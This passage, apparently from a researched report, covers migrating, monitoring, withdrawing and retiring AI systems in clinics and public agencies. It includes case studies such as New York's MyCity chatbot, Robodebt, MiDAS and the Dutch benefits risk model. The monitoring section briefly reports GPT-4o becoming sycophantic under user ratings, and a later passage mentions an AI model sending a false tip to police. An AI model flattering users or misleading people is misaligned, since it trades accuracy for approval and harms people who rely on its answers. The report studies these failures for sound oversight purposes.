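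When the vendor changes the model, the instructions will probably need revising, because wording that works well for one model can make another perform worse. Anthropic starts adjusting Claude Code several weeks before it releases a new model, because each model behaves slightly differently. It still missed the effect of its rule about short answers until engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured the result. A clinic can test its dozen or so instructions the same way. It should hold back perhaps a third of its test cases for a final check, because it may end up fitting the instructions to the cases it tests them on.

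Some settings can't be carried over. Anthropic's newest API version rejects temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in the choice of words, and Google has deprecated it. Institutions that used a low temperature to make answers more repeatable have to find another way. A fine-tuned model, which the customer has trained further on its own examples, is retired with its base model. OpenAI ends new self-serve fine-tuning for the customers who can still use it on 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4o shuts down, so an institution with a fine-tuned GPT-4o can't plan on fine-tuning a successor at OpenAI later.

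Staff need retraining too, since the new model will make different mistakes. For example, Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.7 as much wordier than its predecessor, and a nurse who skims longer drafts may miss an error in the middle. The new model's actual mistakes on the test set make good training material.

A vendor's recommended replacement for a model can change before an institution has finished testing it. In summer 2026 OpenAI advised users of GPT-5 to move to GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A clinic that had already validated GPT-5.6 Sol could keep it, but might have to migrate again sooner. For customers who have run out of time, Google Cloud's guide reduces migration to changing the model's name, testing the most important features and deploying. That may be acceptable for a tool that tidies up meeting notes, but it is too little for one that writes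 to patients.

### Monitoring text that has no score

Institutions can check a risk score against what happened to the patient, but a drafted letter usually has no outcome to check it against, and two very different letters can both be right. To evaluate letters, institutions can combine sampled human review, feedback from users, fixed test questions and a second model that acts as a judge.

Sampled review is the most trustworthy of these and the slowest. Suppose 4% of the clinic's drafts normally contain a serious error, and a clinician reads 50 random drafts a week. The clinician will find an average of two errors a week, or four if a change at the vendor doubles the rate. But even when nothing has changed, about one week in seven has four or more errors, so a single bad week is weak evidence of a change. The cumulative-sum test described earlier suits this kind of count, though it will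 still take some weeks to raise an alarm.

User feedback is faster, and it revealed both sets of Claude faults. Anthropic particularly credits people who posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. An institution can make this easy with a button that saves the complaint, the message, the draft, the time and the model version. Feedback is much less effective at catching faults that users like. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI collected probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and trial users' approval helped get it released. A clinic that has patients rate its replies could likewise reward reassurance over accuracy.

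Running the same test questions every night or every week removes one source of variation. The model's answers still vary, so each question needs several runs. Such a test is good at catching large changes, such as a new filter that makes the model refuse questions about overdoses, but most institutions can't run one large enough to detect small changes. If the 3% drop that Anthropic found meant a fall from 80% to 77% of answers correct, a test would need about 2,300 questions in each of two runs to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. Comparing the two runs question by question reduces that number somewhat.

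The tests also have to use the same version of the product as real work, and use it in the same way. One reason Anthropic missed its 2026 bug was that some of its staff were not using the public version of Claude Code. The bug also appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and a script that asks single questions never leaves a session idle. At the August 2025 misrouting rate of 0.8%, an average of fewer than one question in a run of 100 would have gone to the wrong server. Simple automatic checks on all live drafts can catch some of the problems that tests miss, by counting refusals, unusual lengths, unexpected characters and the share of drafts that staff discard.

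A second language model can read every draft and mark those that break a rule or contradict the patient's record. How well a judge of this kind agrees with experts varies with the task, so the institution has to measure it on its own material, and the obvious measure is misleading. Suppose clinicians find 40 serious errors in 1,000 drafts, while the judge flags 60 drafts and is right about 24. The judge and the clinicians agree on 948 drafts, or 94.8%. A judge that passed everything would score 96%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

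κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.04 × 0.06 + 0.96 × 0.94, or 0.905, so kappa is about 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge found 60% of the serious errors, and 40% of its flags were right, which is more useful for the clinic to know. The clinic can reasonably use the judge to choose which drafts a clinician reads first, but these results are not a good reason to stop sampling the rest.

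Judges can also make the same mistakes as the model they check. All five of the Stanford team's models agreed with nearly a quarter of the commercial scan-reader's errors. A judge's results also depend on its version. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the code behind its 2026 bug, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. That is a single case, but it is a reason to pin the judge's version and to recheck the judge against clinicians whenever it changes. There is also reason to use a judge from a different vendor, because one fault in serving software can affect several of a vendor's models at once.

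### What to put in the contract

Much of this work depends on information that only the vendor has. The terms below follow from the published failures.

| Term | What the deployer should ask for |
|---|---|
| Notice of change | Advance notice of changes to the model, system prompt, filters and default settings, and enough time before a retirement to repeat validation |
| No silent substitution | An error instead of a redirect when the pinned version is unavailable |
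| Logs | The exact version, settings, time and a request number for every answer, in a form the deployer can keep |
| Test access | The old and new versions side by side for the whole notice period, with permission to run and share tests |
| Incident disclosure | Prompt notice of a quality fault, with a list of the deployer's own requests that it affected |
| Price | A limit on increases during the contract, including after a forced move to another model |

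Incident disclosure matters most for work that has already gone out. Anthropic's incident log for September 2025 lists the models and dates affected, but not the individual requests. A clinic that had used Sonnet 4 throughout August could not have told from the log which drafts were affected, so it would have had to recheck all of them or none. Even a vendor willing to investigate may be unable to read the clinic's conversations, so the clinic has good reason to keep its own logs and to agree in advance on how to share a problem case without compromising the patient's privacy.

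The price term is included because redirected customers pay the new model's rates. Google warns that the replacement for Gemini 4 Argon may also use more text to reason through complex tasks, which raises the bill even at the same rate. Fortune cites a report that Anthropic had moved its enterprise customers to usage-based pricing, which one analyst estimated could triple costs for heavy users.

Few institutions publish their contracts with AI vendors, so it is hard to tell how often deployers obtain these terms. The vendors' public policies offer notice of retirement, a recommended replacement and advice to test it, but do not promise notice of changes to serving software or a list of affected requests after a fault. Customers who can bargain sometimes get more. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team and keep using a model after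 its shutdown date. A large hospital group might get this, but a single clinic on standard terms should probably assume that it will not, and use the model only for work it can check or do without.

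## What must be ready for the day a system fails or has to be withdrawn?

When an AI system fails, the institution using it has to stop the harm, keep the work going and correct the errors the system has already made. Most of what this requires, such as a log of the system's past scores, has to be in place before the failure.

| Step | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|
| Report | One place to report anything odd, open to staff and outsiders, and someone who reads the reports every working day |
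| Triage | A severity scale, and access to recent inputs and outputs |
| Decision to stop | A named person on duty who can switch the system off alone, written criteria, and a switch that someone has tested |
| Fallback | Staff with the time and skill to do the work without the system |
| Tracing | A log of every output with its inputs, model version, date and the person concerned |
| Correction | The power to reopen decisions, and money to put them right |
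| Notice to regulators | A list of whom to tell, by when, and a contact at the vendor |
| Cause analysis | A way to save the system exactly as it was when it failed |
| Restart or retirement | Test cases that include the failure, and a plan for closing the system down |

Suppose a city housing office uses a model to score applications for emergency rent support, and caseworkers refuse most applications with low scores. On 2 March, a software update starts sending the model yearly incomes instead of monthly ones, so anyone with a wage appears to earn twelve times as much as they do. The office decides 200 applications a week.

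### The first sign

Six weeks later, a caseworker notices that a family with a very small income has a low score. She may well assume it's a typing error. The American hospital group MedStar lets staff flag AI problems in its safety reports, but its own expert, Ratwani, calls this "a weak solution" in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*. Staff who notice a problem may blame something other than the AI.

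Because of this, the small number of AI reports from hospitals can't be used to tell whether AI rarely causes harm there or staff rarely recognise it when it does. Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority (2025) has identified very few safety reports that describe AI as a cause or contributing factor. It warns that the true number could be higher, since its analysts can miss a case if the reporter doesn't mention AI or name the product. In Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, Jones says that the few reports involving AI more often describe it as helping to identify an event.

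A report form works better if it doesn't ask staff to diagnose the problem. The caseworker can give the case number, the time and what looked wrong, and someone with a list of the office's AI systems can identify the one involved. Even a good form will miss failures where a system doesn't produce an alert it should have. When Penn Medicine's model stopped prompting doctors about some of their sickest patients, the doctors could not have reported the missing prompts.

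Outsiders or the people affected by a fault are sometimes the first to notice it. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police later criticised a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

Triage establishes how serious the fault is and whether it is still going on. At the housing office, someone who can see the model's inputs could look up ten recent low scores and find the inflated incomes within an hour. If staff could see only the scores, they would have to ask the vendor, and more applicants would be refused while they waited.

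### The authority to stop

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024, The Markup and THE CITY reported that it was advising people to break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

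Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). THE CITY (2024) found it still encouraging illegal behaviour the following week. By then the page described the chatbot more prominently as "a beta product" and told users not to treat its answers as legal advice. Such a warning leaves users to check the answers themselves, but a shopkeeper who needs the chatbot probably doesn't know how to check the law.

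The city later changed the underlying model and, in March 2025, extended the chatbot to questions about government services in general. Whether it was good enough by then depends on how its answers are counted. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) covers July and August 2025, when users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The technology office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The comptroller's figure, 71% of rated answers, may overstate dissatisfaction, since people may be more likely to rate an answer that annoyed them. The office also claimed an accuracy of over 95%, but when the comptroller counted every question asked, the figure for August was between 84.8% and 92.7%.

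An institution can use figures like these to decide whether to stop using a system only if someone has decided in advance what level is too low. According to Smart Cities Dive, a follow-up audit by New York State found that the technology office had not yet finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy.

The chatbot was shut down to save money. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was trying to close a budget gap, and a member of his transition team had seen the news reports about the chatbot. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. It was offline by 4 February, about 22 months after the first reports that it gave illegal advice.

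Withdrawing the chatbot in 2024 would have been easier than withdrawing most systems, because business owners could still have used the city's ordinary websites. The city could also have blocked only the topics the chatbot had got wrong, such as wages and housing. But the administration that had to decide had also promoted the project, and Adams had promised "the best chatbot system on the globe".

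It is therefore safer to give the power to stop the system to someone with no stake in its success. The housing office could require its duty manager to suspend the scores whenever a fault may have changed decisions and nobody can rule that out within two hours. Restarting should need more approval than stopping, so that a cautious manager who stops the scores unnecessarily does little damage. The office should also practise switching the scores off, perhaps for an hour twice a year, to find out whether anything else depends on them. Hospitals have stopped systems quickly. The University of Michigan, for example, turned off its sepsis alerts within weeks of the pandemic's start, after nurses complained.

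### Whether the fallback still works

When the scores are turned off, caseworkers have to assess all 200 applications a week by hand. If each takes 40 minutes instead of 10, the office needs another 100 hours a week, or about three full-time staff. If it cut those posts when it introduced the model, it won't have enough staff to carry out its fallback plan.

Staff may also have lost some of the skill they need to work without the system. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the software. Budzyń and colleagues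 compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

Before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, though these were rare in both periods.

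The study can't show that the software caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have had less time for each patient. Osmani also doubts that doctors with over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. However, the later group of patients included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so this difference should have raised the detection rate.

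In their 2025 letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues accept the result but argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. They consider this harmful only if the institution lets the unaided skill disappear. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues say they designed their study to generate hypotheses, and they call for rigorous trials.

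A larger trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

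| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss remains possible. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed very few examinations in the last phase.

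The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, so their situation resembles an unexpected outage. The Norwegian doctors had given it up, which is closer to permanent retirement. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain any lost skill once the software is gone. If so, the first days of an outage would be the most dangerous.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well staff perform with it and without it. A small unit will learn little from these records, because it would need about 820 unassisted examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. Practice is worthwhile for units of any size, and it may be a small unit's only protection, because the loss of skill is hard to see from the finished work. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What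 Is Learning For?*, argues without original data that output can keep improving while people lose the ability to explain or challenge it.

### Finding and correcting the damage

The housing office's fault began with the software update on 2 March, not when the caseworker reported it, so the office has to check six weeks of decisions, 1,200 in all. If it stored every application's inputs, it can correct the incomes, rerun the same version of the model and find the applications that cross the threshold as a result. If 90 do and each takes half an hour to review, the work takes 45 hours. Without the stored inputs, staff have to review all 1,200, which takes 600 hours.

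Rerunning the model won't identify every applicant the fault affected. A caseworker may have treated a barely acceptable score more sceptically than a high one, so the office should also review a sample of refusals whose scores stayed on the same side of the threshold after the rerun. It should reopen wrong decisions itself instead of waiting for appeals, since applicants have no way of knowing about the fault. Some families refused in March may have lost their homes by mid-April, and paying the rent late won't undo that. The office needs to know beforehand whether it has the legal power and the money to offer anything more.

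Wrong answers from a chatbot open to the public are harder to correct, because the institution may not know who used it. The institution can still search its logs for questions the chatbot answered wrongly and publish the correct answers. According to The Markup, the page for the MyCity chatbot said that its "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to the city's main website. That notice would not have told a restaurant owner that the chatbot's advice about tips was wrong.

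### What reporting channels can record

A hospital may also have to tell a regulator. In the United States, reports of harm from medical devices go to MAUDE, a database run by the FDA. Babic, Cohen and colleagues explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) that manufacturers, importers and facilities using a device must report certain events, including malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Some reports are due within 30 days, and those that call for urgent action to protect the public are due within 5 days. Reporting is optional for individual clinicians and patients, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*.

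Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Much of the basic information was missing from these reports, and it was missing more often than in reports on devices in general.

| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
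| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Without a place and a date, an investigator can't match a failure to a software version or a change in a hospital's data. The categories also fit poorly. A report has to describe a malfunction, an injury or a death, but a model that has drifted or works badly for one group of patients may be running as its designers intended. According to both reports filed as deaths, the device was not to blame.

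More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. Babic and colleagues caution that the manufacturers of those devices may just be the most conscientious about reporting, so the devices aren't necessarily the worst. Other devices may have failed without anyone reporting it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices had reported adverse events while 5.8% had been recalled, so at least some of the recalled devices had no reported adverse events.

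Larger numbers of reports don't solve the problem. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) counts at least 1,401 reports on AI devices from 2021 to October 2025. Some concern TruDi, a system that guides surgeons during sinus operations. Aaj News' *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026) says the FDA received eight reports about TruDi in about three years before the manufacturer added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. The comparison does not account for how many operations used the system in each period. In Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, TruDi's present owner says the reports show only that a system was in use when something went wrong. Two patients who had strokes are suing and blame the AI.

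ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, now accepts confidential reports of AI incidents. According to HIT Consultant, its engineers and clinicians contact each reporting organisation. These conversations could supply some of the details that the federal reports lack. For now, a hospital should assume that its own incident file will be the only complete record.

### Finding the cause before restarting

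Before repairing the system, the housing office should save a copy of the model, its settings, the link to the income data and some of the bad inputs, because a repair can destroy the evidence. The software update was the immediate cause, but the fault lasted six weeks because nobody told the model's team about the update and no automatic check rejected a sudden twelvefold rise in incomes. If the office corrects only the income field, the next update could cause the same fault in another field.

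New York's attempt to fix its MyCity chatbot suggests what can happen when an institution tries to repair a system before diagnosing the fault. At a hearing in September 2024, Matthew Fraser, then the city's chief technology officer, described a switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). In 2025 the comptroller's auditors asked the chatbot how a business should dispose of its rubbish. It said it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they asked the same question again. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the answer.

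The technology office replied that generative AI is not always consistent. It said it already ran adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the system fail, but gave the auditors only a one-page summary of a 2023 test as evidence. Before restarting a chatbot, an institution should ask it each question that caused the failure several times and in several wordings. It should decide before this test how many wrong answers would keep the chatbot switched off.

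### When the vendor collapses

A vendor's failure can force an institution to withdraw a system even if the software works. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot to help students and parents with grades, tests and attendance. Its developer, AllHere, had a five-year contract worth up to $6 million. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reports that AllHere furloughed most of its staff on 14 June, by which time the district had paid about half of the $6 million. The district switched the chatbot off three months after its launch, according to Government Technology's *LAUSD Shutters New AI Chatbot As Developer Goes Out of Business*.

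The district told LAist that nobody had alerted it to any red flags about AllHere's finances, and that it stopped payment on a pending invoice as soon as it learned of the collapse. Stopping payment protects the budget but doesn't recover data. EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024) describes how AllHere's chatbot, Ed, brought together dozens of the district's digital tools. LA School Report's *Whistleblower* describes emails that a former AllHere executive sent to the district and others shortly before the company's troubles became public, warning that the chatbot's handling of student data violated basic privacy principles.

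AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. At a hearing, one of its few remaining executives struggled to explain expenses paid to the former chief executive, according to LA School Report. A company in that condition is unlikely to have anyone left who can find every copy of a student's record and prove that each one was deleted.

The aftermath lasted much longer than the chatbot. Prosecutors charged AllHere's former chief executive with fraud in November 2024. In February 2026 the FBI searched the home and office of the district's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, reportedly in connection with the contract. Carvalho resigned in June and denies wrongdoing. Prosecutors had not charged him when *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) described the case.

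A school district can prepare for a vendor's collapse by keeping its own list of what data the vendor and its subcontractors hold, and by controlling the passwords and keys they use to get more. It can then cut off their access the same day without anyone's help. It also needs a contractual right to have the data they already hold returned and deleted, and should test that right by asking for a full export while the vendor is still solvent. Regular financial statements from the vendor might give some warning, but they are of little use if the vendor falsifies them.

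### Retirement as a project

A system can keep affecting people after an institution switches it off. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) calls what remains "AI debris" and divides it into six kinds, each with a question to identify it.

| Kind | What remains | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | General distrust | Are outsiders still sceptical of the institution, even if the system never affected them? |
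| Accountability | Repairs that nobody owns | Can the institution name who is responsible for them today? |
| Capability | Lost skill | Could staff do the work competently without the system? |
| Data | The system's labels in the records | Do current records still contain its classifications? |
| Procedural | Routines built around the system | Does the workflow still assume that its outputs exist? |
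| Equity | Harm nobody has put right | Are particular people still suffering from its past decisions? |

If the housing office retires its model, "low priority" labels may stay in applicants' files as data debris, where a caseworker will read them next year. Caseworkers may also keep refusing anyone above an income level they learned from the scores. This procedural debris is harder to find because nobody wrote the rule down.

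The evidence for these six kinds of debris is thin. One of Frimpong's two cases is a recruiting tool that learned to mark down women's CVs before Amazon abandoned it. Frimpong acknowledges that nobody has documented how the tool affected Amazon's later hiring, so any lasting influence is inferred from how such effects generally arise. The other case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, rests on an official inquiry. Two cases can show that debris is plausible, but not how common it is or which kind does the most harm.

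Frimpong also proposes a withdrawal checklist, with steps numbered from 0 to 12 and evidence that an auditor could ask to see at each one:

- **Steps 0–2:** define what triggers a withdrawal and sign the authorisation, preserve the system's outputs and logs, and record what it was for and how staff really used it.
- **Steps 3–7:** review incidents and near misses, contaminated data, leftover routines, lost skills, and damage to trust and fairness.
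- **Steps 8–12:** keep appeals and redress open, name a responsible officer, carry out the repairs, inform the public, and archive the lessons.

The triggers include outright failure, a vendor's departure and the loss of the ability to maintain the system. An institution therefore has to settle step 0 before launch. Step 9, naming the officer, should also come earlier in the list, because the nine steps before it need someone in charge.

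A more basic problem, according to Frimpong, is that the checklist requires an institution to write down the evidence most likely to be used against it. He doubts that many institutions will do so voluntarily, and expects the checklist to work only if regulators or large buyers demand it and the law gives some protection to those who report failures in good faith. The paper reports no trial of the checklist, and a small institution would probably find thirteen sets of documents too much for a minor tool. But skipping the work on records, appeals and data is hard to justify for a system that affects people's homes, money or health.

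An institution has to keep records for as long as anyone can challenge a decision. If applicants have a year to appeal and the housing office used its last score on 13 April, the office needs the logs, and someone who can explain them, until 13 April the next year. It can't count on running the model again, particularly if a vendor hosted it and has since retired that version, so it should store the score and the reasons for each decision when it makes them. Because these files contain details of people's incomes and homes, the office should restrict access to them once the model is off and delete them when the last deadline has passed.

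Appeals also need a person who can decide the case without relying on the model. If the reviewer sees only the old score, or learned the job by following such scores, the appeal just repeats the model's result. The safest arrangement is to hide the score from the reviewer until they have decided.

Labeling the data matters more than deleting them. The office should mark every field the model wrote so that later readers know its source. It should correct the entries it knows to be wrong, but keep the originals as evidence of why it refused someone. It shouldn't train a successor model on the six weeks of inflated incomes. Even the sound data are incomplete, because they show how families fared after receiving support but not how the refused families would have fared with it. Finally, the office has to find out who else received the scores, because a shelter that sorts its waiting list by them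 will keep doing so until someone tells it to stop.

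## What do abandoned public-sector systems show?

Governments have abandoned many automated systems, most often after officials doubted that the systems worked, or after protests, news reports or lawsuits. Lack of maintenance is seldom recorded as the reason. In the cases that inquiries and auditors have examined most closely, the system was usually flawed from the start.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

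*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. All helped officials make decisions or replaced their judgement. Between February and September 2020, the researchers asked experts in each country for examples and searched news reports and government documents. They wrote a short account of each system and counted the factors behind each decision to pause or cancel. They also studied 12 cases in depth and interviewed 23 people.

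| Factor in the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

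The factors overlap, averaging 2.4 per system. Maintenance is not among them, and the closest is procurement or ownership, with six systems. Redden and colleagues describe how Indiana's contract tied the state to a benefits system that did not work as promised, and how the Australian state of Victoria abandoned an American health records system that did not meet local requirements. Some maintenance failures may also be among the 31 systems with doubts about effectiveness, because the tally doesn't separate systems that decayed from those that never worked.

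Maintenance could hardly have been the problem in at least 21 of the 61 cases. Three involved systems still in development, and the other 18 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on police use of facial recognition. Redden and colleagues warn that some of those police forces may already have tried the technology. Another nine systems ended after a pilot, and public bodies cancelled the remaining 31 after putting them into use.

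The study includes only cancelled systems, which is its main limit. Even if most of the 61 had lacked a monitoring team, that would be weak evidence that the lack led to cancellation if most surviving systems lacked one too. The sample could also understate maintenance failures, because an agency that doesn't monitor a decaying system may never find a reason to cancel it. Good maintenance is also hard to see. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala observe in *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems* that when it succeeds, "it appears as if nothing interesting has happened".

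No comparable count of cancellations seems to have appeared since. The closest is a tally by the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, an American non-profit, which Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites. It lists at least 11 cases in which US states used algorithms to help distribute benefits, often with troubling results. The tally includes cases whether or not the state later stopped using the algorithm, so it can't extend the earlier count.

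### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayment from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), it relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's income evenly over a period. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half, would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits. The scheme could then raise a debt against them even if they had claimed correctly.

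In 2014, before robodebt launched, legal advice to the government raised concerns about the plan, including how it would calculate incomes, according to The New Daily's *Government warned about legal problems two years before robodebt* (2022). The government still went ahead. By late 2016 the scheme had grown from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week, the legal magazine LSJ reports, and it faced heavy public criticism.

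Ministers could have stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme at any time. A royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded that if the minister Christian Porter had promptly asked for legal advice in early 2017, the department would probably have found the scheme unlawful and ended it, according to The New Daily (2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also examined the government's lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner, all of whom might have stopped the scheme but did not or could not. The ombudsman investigated in 2017, but a deputy secretary of the department misled the investigation, according to a later anti-corruption report described in Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

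In November 2019, nearly five years after the legal advice, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* attributes the scheme's end to a Federal Court finding late that year that it was unlawful. By then the scheme had recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

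### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of them.

That figure covers cases the computer decided alone. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) describes a second group of about 28,000 cases in which staff had some involvement. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so this doesn't prove that they halved the error rate.

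Averaging wages was the main fault here too. In 72% of the reversals in the second group, the agency had spread someone's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that the person was working in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

The first warning is hard to date. According to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), by April 2016 the station had spent about a year reporting on innocent people the system had accused of fraud, so its reports began only a few months before the agency stopped automated fraud decisions in August 2015. Appeals could have given an earlier warning. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a state audit in which only 8% of appeals confirmed the fraud finding. But another audit found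 that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. Without those appeals, the agency also lacked ground-truth labels that would have exposed the errors.

The agency's directors could have ended the automated decisions, but none stayed long. Bridge Michigan reports that the director appointed in October 2021 was the 11th in 11 years. State auditors criticised the agency at least five times between 2011 and January 2017, though not always over fraud, according to the Associated Press (2017). Redden and colleagues attribute the end of the automated decisions to pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit. MiDAS itself kept running, and WEMU (2024) reported that the agency was still replacing it in 2024.

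### The Dutch risk model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits office used a model every month to choose which applications for rent and childcare benefits its staff should check by hand. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It scored each new application from 0 to 1 based on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and its childcare. A staff member decided each selected case but could not see why the model had selected it. New applicants got no money until the check was over.

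One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. The regulator had first received a tip in April 2017 that the benefits office might be checking non-Dutch applicants more often. That July, the tax authority, which then ran the office, denied using nationality to select people for extra checks. The benefits director did not correct this until April 2019. The regulator's chairman said, "We were misled several times," according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

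The office removed the nationality indicator in October 2018 because staff found, when they retrained the model, that it no longer helped predict incorrect applications, not because it was unlawful. The tax authority said it updated the model regularly, so the system had working maintenance, at least in the technical sense. Staff would presumably have kept the indicator if it had still been useful.

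The office last used the model 31 months after the tip, and its managers formally ended its use in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister €2.75 million. The authority could not confirm which indicators the model used before March 2016 because nobody had documented its earlier training. In January 2025, members of parliament were still asking for a last attempt to reconstruct how the model came about, according to a letter from DG Toeslagen (2025), the finance ministry's benefits directorate.

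The model was only part of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The benefits office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), reports that the model selected more than 80,000 people for manual review, about 5,500 of whom are officially recognised victims. It found no sign that staff treated these applicants more harshly than people selected in other ways, though this finding is weaker for rent benefits because the comparison group proved unsuitable. The study did not examine whether the model should have selected these people at all. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), by the Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service, spreads the blame much more widely, over flawed laws that treated small mistakes as fraud and over failures by the cabinet,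 parliament and the courts.

### Smart Check

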